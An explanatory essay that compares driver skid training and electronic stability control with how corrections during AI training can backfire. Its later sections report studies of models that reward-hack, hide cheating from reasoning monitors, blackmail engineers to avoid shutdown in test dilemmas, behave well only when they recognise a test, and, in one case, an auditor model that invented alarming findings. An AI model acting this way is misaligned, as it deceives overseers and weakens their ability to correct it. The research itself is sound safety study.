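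Norway added slippery-road and night-driving courses to its driver training in 1979 and split the training into two phases. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, measured the effect on accident risk. The first-phase courses made no difference. In the second phase, the night-driving course lowered the risk for a couple of years, but the slippery-road course raised it. Both effects appeared only among men.

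Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990. Beanland and Huemmer (2021) report in *The effectiveness of advanced driver training* that the course was designed to emphasise awareness of risk over handling, and taught learners, for example, to avoid slippery roads altogether. Katila and colleagues evaluated it by mailing a questionnaire to 41,000 new drivers, half licensed the year before the change and half the year after. About three-quarters replied. The training had no detectable effect on slippery-road accidents among either men or women. In a smaller survey of about 1,300 drivers, those who had taken the course were more confident on slippery roads and less afraid of them, although its designers had tried to prevent this.

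Unlike the Finnish drivers, the American teenagers in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* (Farmer and Wells, 2015) were assigned to their groups at random. The study followed 2,976 teenagers who had finished basic training at a Maryland driving school, half of whom were offered a free 90-minute skid course. The course used a car with a hydraulic frame that took weight off its wheels, so it lost grip at only 10 to 20 mph. The instructors concentrated on teaching students to avoid skids. Police recorded 8.7 crashes per 100,000 days among teenagers who got the offer and 8.6 among those who didn't.

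This trial was a good test of offering the course but a very weak test of taking it, because only 16 percent of those offered it completed it. Even if the course had prevented every crash among its students, the crash rate in the offered group would have fallen by only about 15 percent, which the trial couldn't reliably detect with 100 crashes in each group. The teenagers who took the course crashed less often, 6.7 times per 100,000 days, but that figure is based on 12 crashes among volunteers.

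Low uptake may be avoidable. Farmer and Wells describe a similar experiment in Portland, Oregon, where 622 of 1,018 students accepted. High-school instructors recruited the students, who trained alongside classmates, and vans took them to the track.

In *Effects of an advanced driver training program* (2020), Wang, Foss and colleagues randomly assigned 599 young traffic offenders in a trial of another advanced course. NHTSA cites their work as evidence that people who take such courses may be more likely to crash, or may crash sooner, than those who don't. The agency adds that few of these courses have been properly evaluated.

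### Is overconfidence to blame?

Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008), in *Differensiert føreropplæring*, summarise Glad's own explanation for the Norwegian result. The course emphasised handling skills, which may have given men too much faith in their ability and too little respect for ice, so they may have driven less carefully.

Better skills could lead to more crashes if drivers respond by taking more risks. Suppose that untrained drivers skid 10 times in a winter and recover from 20 percent of the skids, so they crash 8 times. A course doubles their recovery rate to 40 percent. If they drive as before, they now crash 6 times. But if they go faster, or go out on icy days when they used to stay home, they may skid more often. If the number of skids rises by more than a third, to above about 13, they crash more than they did before the course.

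In a Stockholm experiment, Gregersen tested whether training raises confidence more than skill. He randomly divided 53 learner drivers into two groups and gave each 30 minutes in a car that simulated low grip. One group practised braking and swerving until they were as good at it as possible. The other group learned that their ability to brake and swerve in an emergency was limited and unpredictable. A week later, the first group rated their own skill higher, but the two groups performed equally well.

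That result supports the first step of Glad's explanation, but Gregersen didn't measure crashes. The Finnish drivers also became more confident, but their slippery-road accidents did not increase. Perhaps they used their new confidence sensibly, or greater awareness of risk made up for it. A survey in Maryland found no sign of overconfidence among the teenagers who had taken the course, though only about a third of the people invited responded.

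Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg evaluated a course designed to reduce overconfidence. Instructors near Lillehammer sorted learners by their attitudes to speed and risk. In a braking demonstration, they typically put the risk-takers in a car meant to fail and the cautious learners in one meant to succeed. Compared with the ordinary course, this had no significant effect on accidents, although 169 learners were too few to rule out a large effect. The learners' confidence changed after both courses. The plan's premise was also doubtful, because the risk-takers had been no more confident than the others to begin with. Some risk-takers felt that the instructors were picking on them.

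Training can also increase crashes without making anyone overconfident. In a trial in DeKalb County, Georgia, researchers randomly assigned more than 16,000 students to one of two driving courses or to none. *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement* (de Winter and Kovácsová, 2016) describes a reanalysis in which students assigned to the more thorough course were 16 percent more likely to get a licence than those assigned to none, and 11 percent more likely to crash. They may have had more crashes only because more of them were driving.

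Overconfidence is therefore a plausible explanation for the Norwegian men's results, but the evidence doesn't show that skid training generally causes it. The evidence against relying on skid courses is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why they fail. Beanland and Huemmer found that most evaluations of courses with on-road training showed either no effect on safety or a harmful one.

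Other kinds of driver training may do better. Beanland and Huemmer report that after Denmark introduced a more structured curriculum that emphasized spotting hazards, new drivers had 17 percent fewer multi-vehicle crashes in their first 18 months. Their single-vehicle crashes, the kind that skids often cause, did not fall significantly.

### Professionals and upset training

Slippery-road courses don't seem to work even for professional drivers. Christensen and Glad (1996) used three methods to compare Norwegian heavy-vehicle drivers who had taken a course with those who hadn't. Accident risk was higher after the course by all three methods, though only one result was statistically significant. They concluded that the course had not lowered the risk and may or may not have raised it.

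Airline pilots are a more promising case, because they train repeatedly and have less freedom to take extra risks afterwards. Upset recovery training prepares them for an aircraft that has pitched, rolled or slowed far outside its normal range. They study the aerodynamics, then practise recoveries, mostly in simulators.

*An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* (Rogers, Boquet and colleagues, 2009) reports that until then, apparently no research had shown that simulator practice of this kind helped pilots in a real aircraft. The researchers trained pilots on desktop flight simulators and tested them in two kinds of light aircraft. *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training* (Leland, Rogers and colleagues, 2009) then compared desktop training with training in a centrifuge, which spins the pilot to reproduce the forces of an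 upset.

In this research, which the US Federal Aviation Administration funded, simulator training significantly improved pilots' recoveries from a serious upset, but they still recovered far less well than pilots with aerobatic experience (AeroSafety World, 2009). Some of the gap may come from the kind of person who takes up aerobatics. But aerobatic pilots have also felt the forces and the disorientation many times, which a desktop simulator can't reproduce.

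Pilots can also train in real aircraft. Calspan, an American company, uses aircraft with programmable handling to imitate an airliner going out of control. It says it trained more than 500 commercial pilots between 1998 and 2012. Its first study compared training methods using five groups of eight airline pilots. Groups of that size can reveal a large difference in flying skill, but no such study can show whether training prevents crashes, because airline upsets are too rare.

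There is less evidence about how long the skill lasts. The 2009 experiments tested transfer, meaning whether a lesson learned in one machine works in another. Retention also matters, because a pilot may not need the recovery until ten years after learning it, if ever. An operator can measure retention by giving pilots an unannounced upset in the simulator months after their last practice. Pilots who do poorly on the first attempt but well on the second haven't completely forgotten the lesson, but they might not get a second attempt in a real upset.

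Training can also teach the wrong correction. The Flight Safety Foundation describes instructors who taught pilots to begin a stall recovery with full power and to lose as little height as possible. A pilot trying to save height will be reluctant to lower the nose, which is necessary to end the stall. Pilots have also learned techniques that work in a simulator but would fail in the aircraft. Practising such a technique more thoroughly makes it harder to replace.

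### Steering as a statement of intention

Electronic stability control changes the car instead of the driver. *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (Dang, 2007) describes how it works. Sensors measure the car's speed, steering wheel angle, sideways acceleration and yaw rate (how fast it is rotating). A computer uses the steering to work out where the driver wants to go and compares this with what the car is doing. If the two differ too much, the system brakes individual wheels and may reduce engine power.

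At moderate speeds, with good grip, the intended yaw rate is roughly

intended yaw rate = speed × tan(front-wheel angle) ÷ distance between the axles

Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles enters a wet left-hand bend at 50 km/h, with its front wheels turned 3 degrees. The formula gives a turning rate of about 15 degrees per second. If the sensors measure 25, the tail is sliding out. The computer brakes the right front wheel, on the outside of the bend. Because that wheel is to the right of the car's centre, the braking force twists the car back to the right. Braking also uses up some of the tyre's grip, so the tyre pushes the nose into the bend with less force.

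A braking force of 2,000 newtons acting 0.75 metres from the centre line produces a twist of 1,500 newton-metres. In a typical family car, that would remove the extra 10 degrees per second in about 0.3 seconds, ignoring the other forces on the tyres. If the sensors measured 8 degrees per second instead of 25, the car would be running wide, and the computer would typically brake the left rear wheel to turn the car further into the bend.

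A driver has only one brake pedal, so they couldn't make either correction. They also don't have to know about countersteering. They turn the wheel towards where they want to go, as usual, and the computer finds a way to get the car there. The Lunar Lander assistance similarly replaced a player's action with one that had the result the player expected.

A frightened driver on ice, however, may turn the wheel so far left that the formula gives a turn rate the car can't hold. The highest rate it can hold is its available sideways acceleration divided by its speed. If the ice allows 1 m/s² at 50 km/h, the limit is about 4 degrees per second. The computer has to keep its target below this limit, or it would allow the spin it is meant to prevent. Ice also reduces the available braking force. If the tyre can provide only 500 newtons, removing the same extra rotation takes about four times as long.

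### How many crashes stability control prevents

NHTSA first evaluated stability control in 2004 by comparing models before and after it became standard on them. Later evaluations used the same method on more vehicles. The table shows the estimated reductions in police-reported crashes.

| Evaluation | Type of crash | Cars | Light trucks, vans and SUVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's first, 2004 | Single-vehicle | 35% | 67% (SUVs only) |
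| Dang, 2007 | Run-off-road | 45% | 72% |
| Dang, 2007 | Rollover | 64% | 85% |
| Sivinski, 2011 | Rollover | 72% | 64% |
| Webb, 2025 | Rollover | 48% for all types together | |

For fatal run-off-road crashes, Dang's estimates were 36 percent for cars and 70 percent for the larger vehicles.

The older studies had no record of how far each car had travelled, so they used as a baseline crashes that stability control can hardly affect, such as those in which another driver runs into the back of a stationary car. If a car model had 100 rollovers for every 1,000 of these crashes before the change and 36 afterwards, the estimated reduction would be 64 percent.

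This method has weaknesses. Most of the early systems were in luxury vehicles, whose owners may not be typical. Comparing the same model before and after it gained stability control reduces this problem, but the cars without it are then usually older when they crash, and may have worn tyres or different owners. Dang cites a University of Michigan study that checked for this by looking only at vehicles up to three years old, and still found significant reductions.

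Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, used a different method, so the lower figure doesn't show that the technology has become less effective. Webb analysed police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015 and estimated how likely each was to be a single-vehicle rollover, allowing for vehicle type and speed. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 67 percent. About half of the records had no travel speed, so Webb had to leave those vehicles out. The estimate describes rollovers as a share of crashes, not per mile driven.

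If stability control makes people drive faster, adjusting for speed hides that extra danger. As a rough check, each additional mile per hour in Webb's model raises the risk of a rollover by about 4.5 percent, so drivers would have to go nearly 15 mph faster to cancel the benefit. Drivers may well lose some of the benefit by speeding up, but they are unlikely to lose all of it.

The benefit is mostly limited to crashes that involve loss of control. Sivinski (2011), in *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control*, found that all police-reported crashes fell by only 6 percent and fatal ones by 18 percent. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals were 9 percent more likely in vehicles with stability control. That increase could easily be due to chance, but Dang had also found an increase, and NHTSA planned to look again when it had more data.

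Even with these uncertainties, the evidence for stability control is much stronger than the evidence for skid courses. Stability control also reaches more people. It has been compulsory on new light vehicles in the United States since September 2011, and it works for drivers who would never sign up for a course. Farmer and Wells calculated that if 16 percent of drivers took a course that cut their risk by 30 percent, the overall risk would fall by only about 5 percent.

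### Which remedy to choose

A drill is most likely to work when people can recognise the dangerous state in time and practise the response often on realistic equipment. Motorcyclists get that practice at every bend, while drivers seldom skid. Stalls are also rare, but airlines can make pilots practise recovering from them, and a pilot with enough height has some time to do so.

The designer should also ask whether trained people can choose to enter the dangerous state more often. A driver who feels confident on ice can choose to set out in a snowstorm, while an airline pilot who has learned to recover from a stall has no reason to fly closer to one. Anyone evaluating a drill should therefore measure how people behave afterwards as well as how well they perform it. Gregersen's method of comparing people's estimates of their skill with their test results would give an early warning of overconfidence.

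Changing the controls makes more sense when an input shows clearly what the person wants and the machine can measure whether it is happening. The angle of a steering wheel nearly always shows which way the driver wants to go. An exception is when a skilled driver countersteers, turning the wheel away from the bend they still want to follow. If the computer treats the wheel angle as the intended direction, it does little harm at first, because stopping the slide also requires twisting the car that way. But if it continues to do so, it may help swing the car too far.

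Stability control also can't correct a driver's bad choice of direction. If a driver steers towards a tree, the system will help the car follow that path. Filters against pilot-induced oscillation have a similar limit, since they can soften or retime a pilot's command but can't detect whether the pilot has chosen the right flight path.

When the controls hide a danger, people may also stop learning about it. Sivinski notes that drivers often don't realise that stability control has acted. A driver who nearly spun may conclude that the road had plenty of grip. De Winter and Kovácsová say that nobody knows whether learner drivers should experience stability control working; the concern is that it might make them overconfident. A car could at least tell the driver afterwards that it had prevented a skid, and suggest a lower speed.

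The worst case is a system that switches off just when people need it, as the stall protection did on Flight 447. If a designer can't keep the translation working through likely faults, people will need to practise without it, and the controls should make it obvious when it is off.

A car that learns from its drivers also has to record what stability control was doing. Suppose a driver turns left on ice and the system prevents a spin by braking the right front wheel. If the car saves only the steering angle and the safe result, it may learn that turning left cures a skid, which would be dangerous in a car without stability control or in the same car with a failed sensor. If it also records the braking of each wheel, it can learn where the driver wanted to go without attributing the recovery to the driver's steering.

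## Correcting AI models that people cannot predict

A car's log can show which part of a recovery came from the driver and which came from the brakes. Engineers who train an AI model know exactly which answers they rewarded or penalised, but each correction changes a vast number of values inside the model, and nobody can tell from those values which habits will change. A training penalty can therefore make things worse, as turning the wheel on ice can, because it acts on something other than what the person intended.

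### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers check it for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its trainers did not want. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that just prints the answers needed to pass the tests.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), compares the start of the run with the end.

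| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions that go with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose to 126, in line with the suspicious features. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, the model mostly wrote less about its hacks, and the 61 percent fall greatly overstates the improvement. Pulling up on Flight 447 had silenced the stall warning in a similar way.

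In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the penalty, hacking-related wording stayed roughly level, which is fair evidence that the penalty caused the change. But Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Most hacks were also still visible in the reasoning at the end.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had produced the same effect on purpose in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks while a second model read its reasoning, which caught more cheating than checking its actions alone. They then withheld reward when the reasoning showed that the model was cheating. After enough training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed that it intended to.

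Baum (2026) explains in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* why any penalty that depends on an imperfect monitor carries this risk. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.60 and a shortcut earns 0.95 before penalties. If the monitor catches half of all shortcuts and each one caught receives a penalty of 1, shortcuts earn 0.45 on average and training favours honest attempts. But if the model comes across a kind of shortcut that the monitor catches only 10 percent of the time, that kind earns 0.85 on average and training favours it instead.

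The engineers could raise the penalty to 5, and the model would then gain from shortcuts only if the monitor caught fewer than 7 percent of them. But the model would also gain five times as much from every drop in detection. The larger penalty therefore strengthens the pressure towards shortcuts people can't see, even as it discourages the visible ones. Baum concludes that more training can make a model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

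This argument is about incentives, which models need not fully follow. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) cites a recent report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This seems right because it keeps the reasoning useful for monitoring the model, though such monitoring is still imperfect. Baum argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning, in which a model finds excuses for a violation, even when nobody scores the reasoning directly.

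### Asking for the behaviour you want to prevent

Some corrections, like countersteering, look wrong but help. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reduced models' bad behaviour by telling them during training to misbehave.

In their first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a small open model, by training it further on solutions to simple programming problems. Every solution was a hack that hard-coded the answer to pass the single test in the question. For the inoculated version, they added an instruction to each problem asking for code that would pass only that test. They then gave the model new problems without the instruction and checked its solutions against the visible test and two hidden ones.

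The inoculated models hacked less and solved more problems correctly than models trained on the same hacks without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before the training, even though all its training examples were hacks. Wichers and colleagues think it learned useful things from the hacks, such as correct syntax, without picking up the habit of hacking. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well.

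They tried the method on three other bad habits too.

| Model and task | Habit in the training data | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B, arithmetic | Agreeing with a user who is always right | Most instructions that treated the user as right reduced agreement with wrong answers |
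| Qwen-2-7B, replies on Reddit | Persuasive but abusive replies | Four of five instructions reduced harassment more than a safety instruction used only at test time |

If a car's data includes its own braking, a model trained on that data can attribute the recovery to the braking instead of the driver's left turn. Inoculation probably works similarly, because an instruction to cheat can account for the cheating seen in training, so training changes the model's behaviour less when the instruction is absent.

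As a simplification, suppose each training example pushes the model towards the example's response with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model would have given that response anyway. If the model would hack 5 percent of the time, an example of hacking pushes with a strength of 0.95. An instruction that raises the probability to 80 percent reduces the push to 0.20, which leaves less to carry over into ordinary use.

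The results partly support that account. Instructions that made a model misbehave more before training tended to inoculate it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. But inoculation still worked on Qwen, even though none of the instructions made it hack before training, so the push can't fully explain why inoculation works.

The method also depends on small differences in wording. On the arithmetic task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond", which people would be unlikely to predict from reading the two sentences.

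More seriously, the misbehaviour can come back. Training a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. One proposed remedy is inoculation, which *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested by fine-tuning eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation) that told them to be malicious and evil. The copies still misbehaved under various other system prompts, including a benign one.

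*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a later version of the method, which uses an invented word for quarantine as the cue. On questions similar to the training data, its models had a misalignment score of 0.21 without any cue. The score rose to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.38 for a sandbox. On less similar questions, the scores were lower but ranked in the same order. Programmers routinely run software in sandboxes, so a coding model could easily encounter that last cue in ordinary work.

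Inoculation therefore seems useful when engineers can't clean their data, provided they test the finished model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the inoculation. The model may still show the bad habit in response to the latter, and engineers who test only ordinary prompts would miss it.

### Good scores on the wrong test

In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and reported that they sometimes did serious harm. Some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The obvious correction is to train a model on similar dilemmas with good answers.

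Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. It improved scores on the original test but not on separate audits of the models' behaviour in other situations. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the model itself faced no dilemma in those examples. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

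The summary *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses to test-like cases lowered the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent, and that adding the ethical reasoning behind the same responses lowered it to 3 percent. A set of advice examples totalling 3 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases.

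An engineer who looked only at the original test would have thought the direct correction was working and might have added more of it. The Air France co-pilots' stall practice left a similar gap.

### When the model may know better

In all of these cases, people correctly identified bad behaviour but misjudged how their correction would change it. People can also misjudge the behaviour itself. For example, a researcher may reject a very good experiment that a model proposes because it seems strange.

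In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight AI research problems, such as curating training data or protecting a model against hostile prompts. The model under test decided only what to try and what to conclude. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics chip.

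They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

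The 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The trend is also uncertain. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn did not test what happens when an expert overrules the model, but a simple calculation can illustrate it. Suppose that in a choice between two experiments, the model picks the better one 70 percent of the time and the expert 55 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. They would disagree 48 percent of the time, and the model would be right in about two-thirds of those cases. An expert who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would therefore make the choice worse about twice as often as better. But the expert would still be right in about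 a third of the disagreements, so running both experiments would be better when they are cheap.

People can also have good reason to reject a model's research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents had several days, a large budget and no hints about promising approaches. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and gave one a 2 and the other a 1.

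Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed. According to the logs, one agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five hours, and both agents dropped reasonable ideas after small, weak tests. People make a similar mistake when they give up on the right correction because an inverse response starts the wrong way.

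Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. But a check with a different model and different software produced similar failures. The agents did all the engineering, and the reviewers found a few minor results interesting.

The two studies are compatible. TasteVal's problems have quick feedback and a numerical score, so a model can try an idea, check the result and try again. An open-ended paper has no such score for the agent to use in correcting its mistakes. People's objections are most useful for that kind of work, especially when they can point to an error that someone else can confirm.

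Some measures of research judgement can't show whether models or people judge better, because they treat human choices as the correct answer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers in the same fields went on to publish, and the models fell well short. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and its main measure is how often a model agrees with experienced researchers. Human researchers agree with the test's answers an estimated 77 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. The *IdeaTaste* result suggests that models choose differently from people, but a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

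### What to use instead of intuition

A machine-checked proof is the strongest substitute, where one is possible. The model writes its argument in a formal language, and a small, well-tested program checks that each step follows from the last, so the person does not have to find the argument plausible or even understand it.

A proof checker confirms only the statement someone wrote down. A proof that a program has no memory errors, for example, doesn't show that its answers are right. Nobody has a formal statement of honesty or good advice for a model to prove. People therefore still need judgement, but they can use it to decide whether the statement is the right one.

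If nobody can define a behaviour formally, engineers can still test it with audits that do not resemble the training data. Such audits revealed that the improvement in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment was narrow. But an audit loses its value if engineers train on it or keep adjusting the model until it passes.

AI systems can run many more audits than people can, but they need checking too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and find behaviours the researchers had planted in them. Under two early reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when many of the models it investigated had nothing wrong with them. Without these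 models, the auditor raised too many false alarms.

The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. That is encouraging, but Rosu and Wang also cite evidence that auditing systems in real use largely fail when somebody has trained the model to resist them. An audit that finds no faults is therefore better evidence that a model has no accidental faults than that it has no concealed ones.

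Engineers can also try a correction on a small model first. Google's accident in a small run and the inoculation experiments both show that cheap trials can reveal surprising effects. But an effect found in one model may not appear in another, even one of roughly similar size. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour on a range of other tests. They got the same result with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training examples were not good enough for the newer models, or that those models had less room to improve.

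If a correction does harm in a trial on a small model, engineers have good reason to stop and find out why. They learn less from a trial that shows no harm, because a larger model may be able to do things the small one can't, such as recognising what the monitor checks.

The last substitute is to have one AI review another's work. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could get reviews from a copy of themselves that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside reviewing tools. The copy never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have redesigned the study. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool.

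A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate on those papers, because both deserved rejection. Testing whether an AI reviewer can tell good work from bad requires giving it both. It also helps to ask the reviewer for the one flaw that would justify rejecting the work, rather than a complete list of flaws.

Jaffe and Sherburn used AI review for a narrower job, finding scores obtained in ways the rules did not allow. An AI auditor read the full record of every run, and people checked everything it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four leading models, including Opus 5.5. AI review is well suited to narrow questions like this, since a person can quickly confirm that a rule was broken. But people checked nothing else, so they would not have noticed a hack the auditor missed. The auditor was also based on Opus 5.5, one of the models it was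 judging, and could share that model's blind spots.

### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

Engineers can write equations for a sliding tyre and calculate roughly where the car will go. They wrote the rule by which training changes the numbers inside an AI model, but they have no equations for how those changes will affect its behaviour, so they can't work out a safe gain in advance the way an aircraft designer can.

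A correction's effect also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical fine-tuning but ended up with different values because they had previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. A correction that worked on last year's model may therefore affect this year's model differently.

Even a regular process could surprise people. Suppose a shortcut earns more reward than doing the task properly, and every 10 steps of training double the odds that the model uses it. A shortcut that starts in 0.1 percent of answers would appear in 1 percent after about 33 steps, 50 percent after 100 and 90 percent after 131. An engineer who checks at step 33 would see almost nothing wrong. Real training is unlikely to be this regular, which makes the timing even harder to predict.

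Researchers are starting to measure these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework could replace some of the guesswork about why a trait spread, but predicting what a new correction will do is harder.

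A second difference from driving on ice is that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt resembles its training. Baum warns that a model that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks could learn to follow safety rules only during that training. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to resist retraining, but that request doesn't show that training has produced this behaviour. Engineers can give a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test. If its behaviour changes, the correction has probably taught it when to behave well, and more of the same correction may only make it better at telling tests from ordinary tasks.

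AI developers can save a copy of a model, apply a correction to some copies and not to others, and compare them, whereas the driver on the icy bend never finds out what the car would have done alone. Developers need several copies of each kind because two training runs can differ by chance. Wichers and colleagues averaged most of their results over at least five runs. Developers can also use a saved copy to undo a bad correction, as long as somebody notices the harm while the old version still exists.
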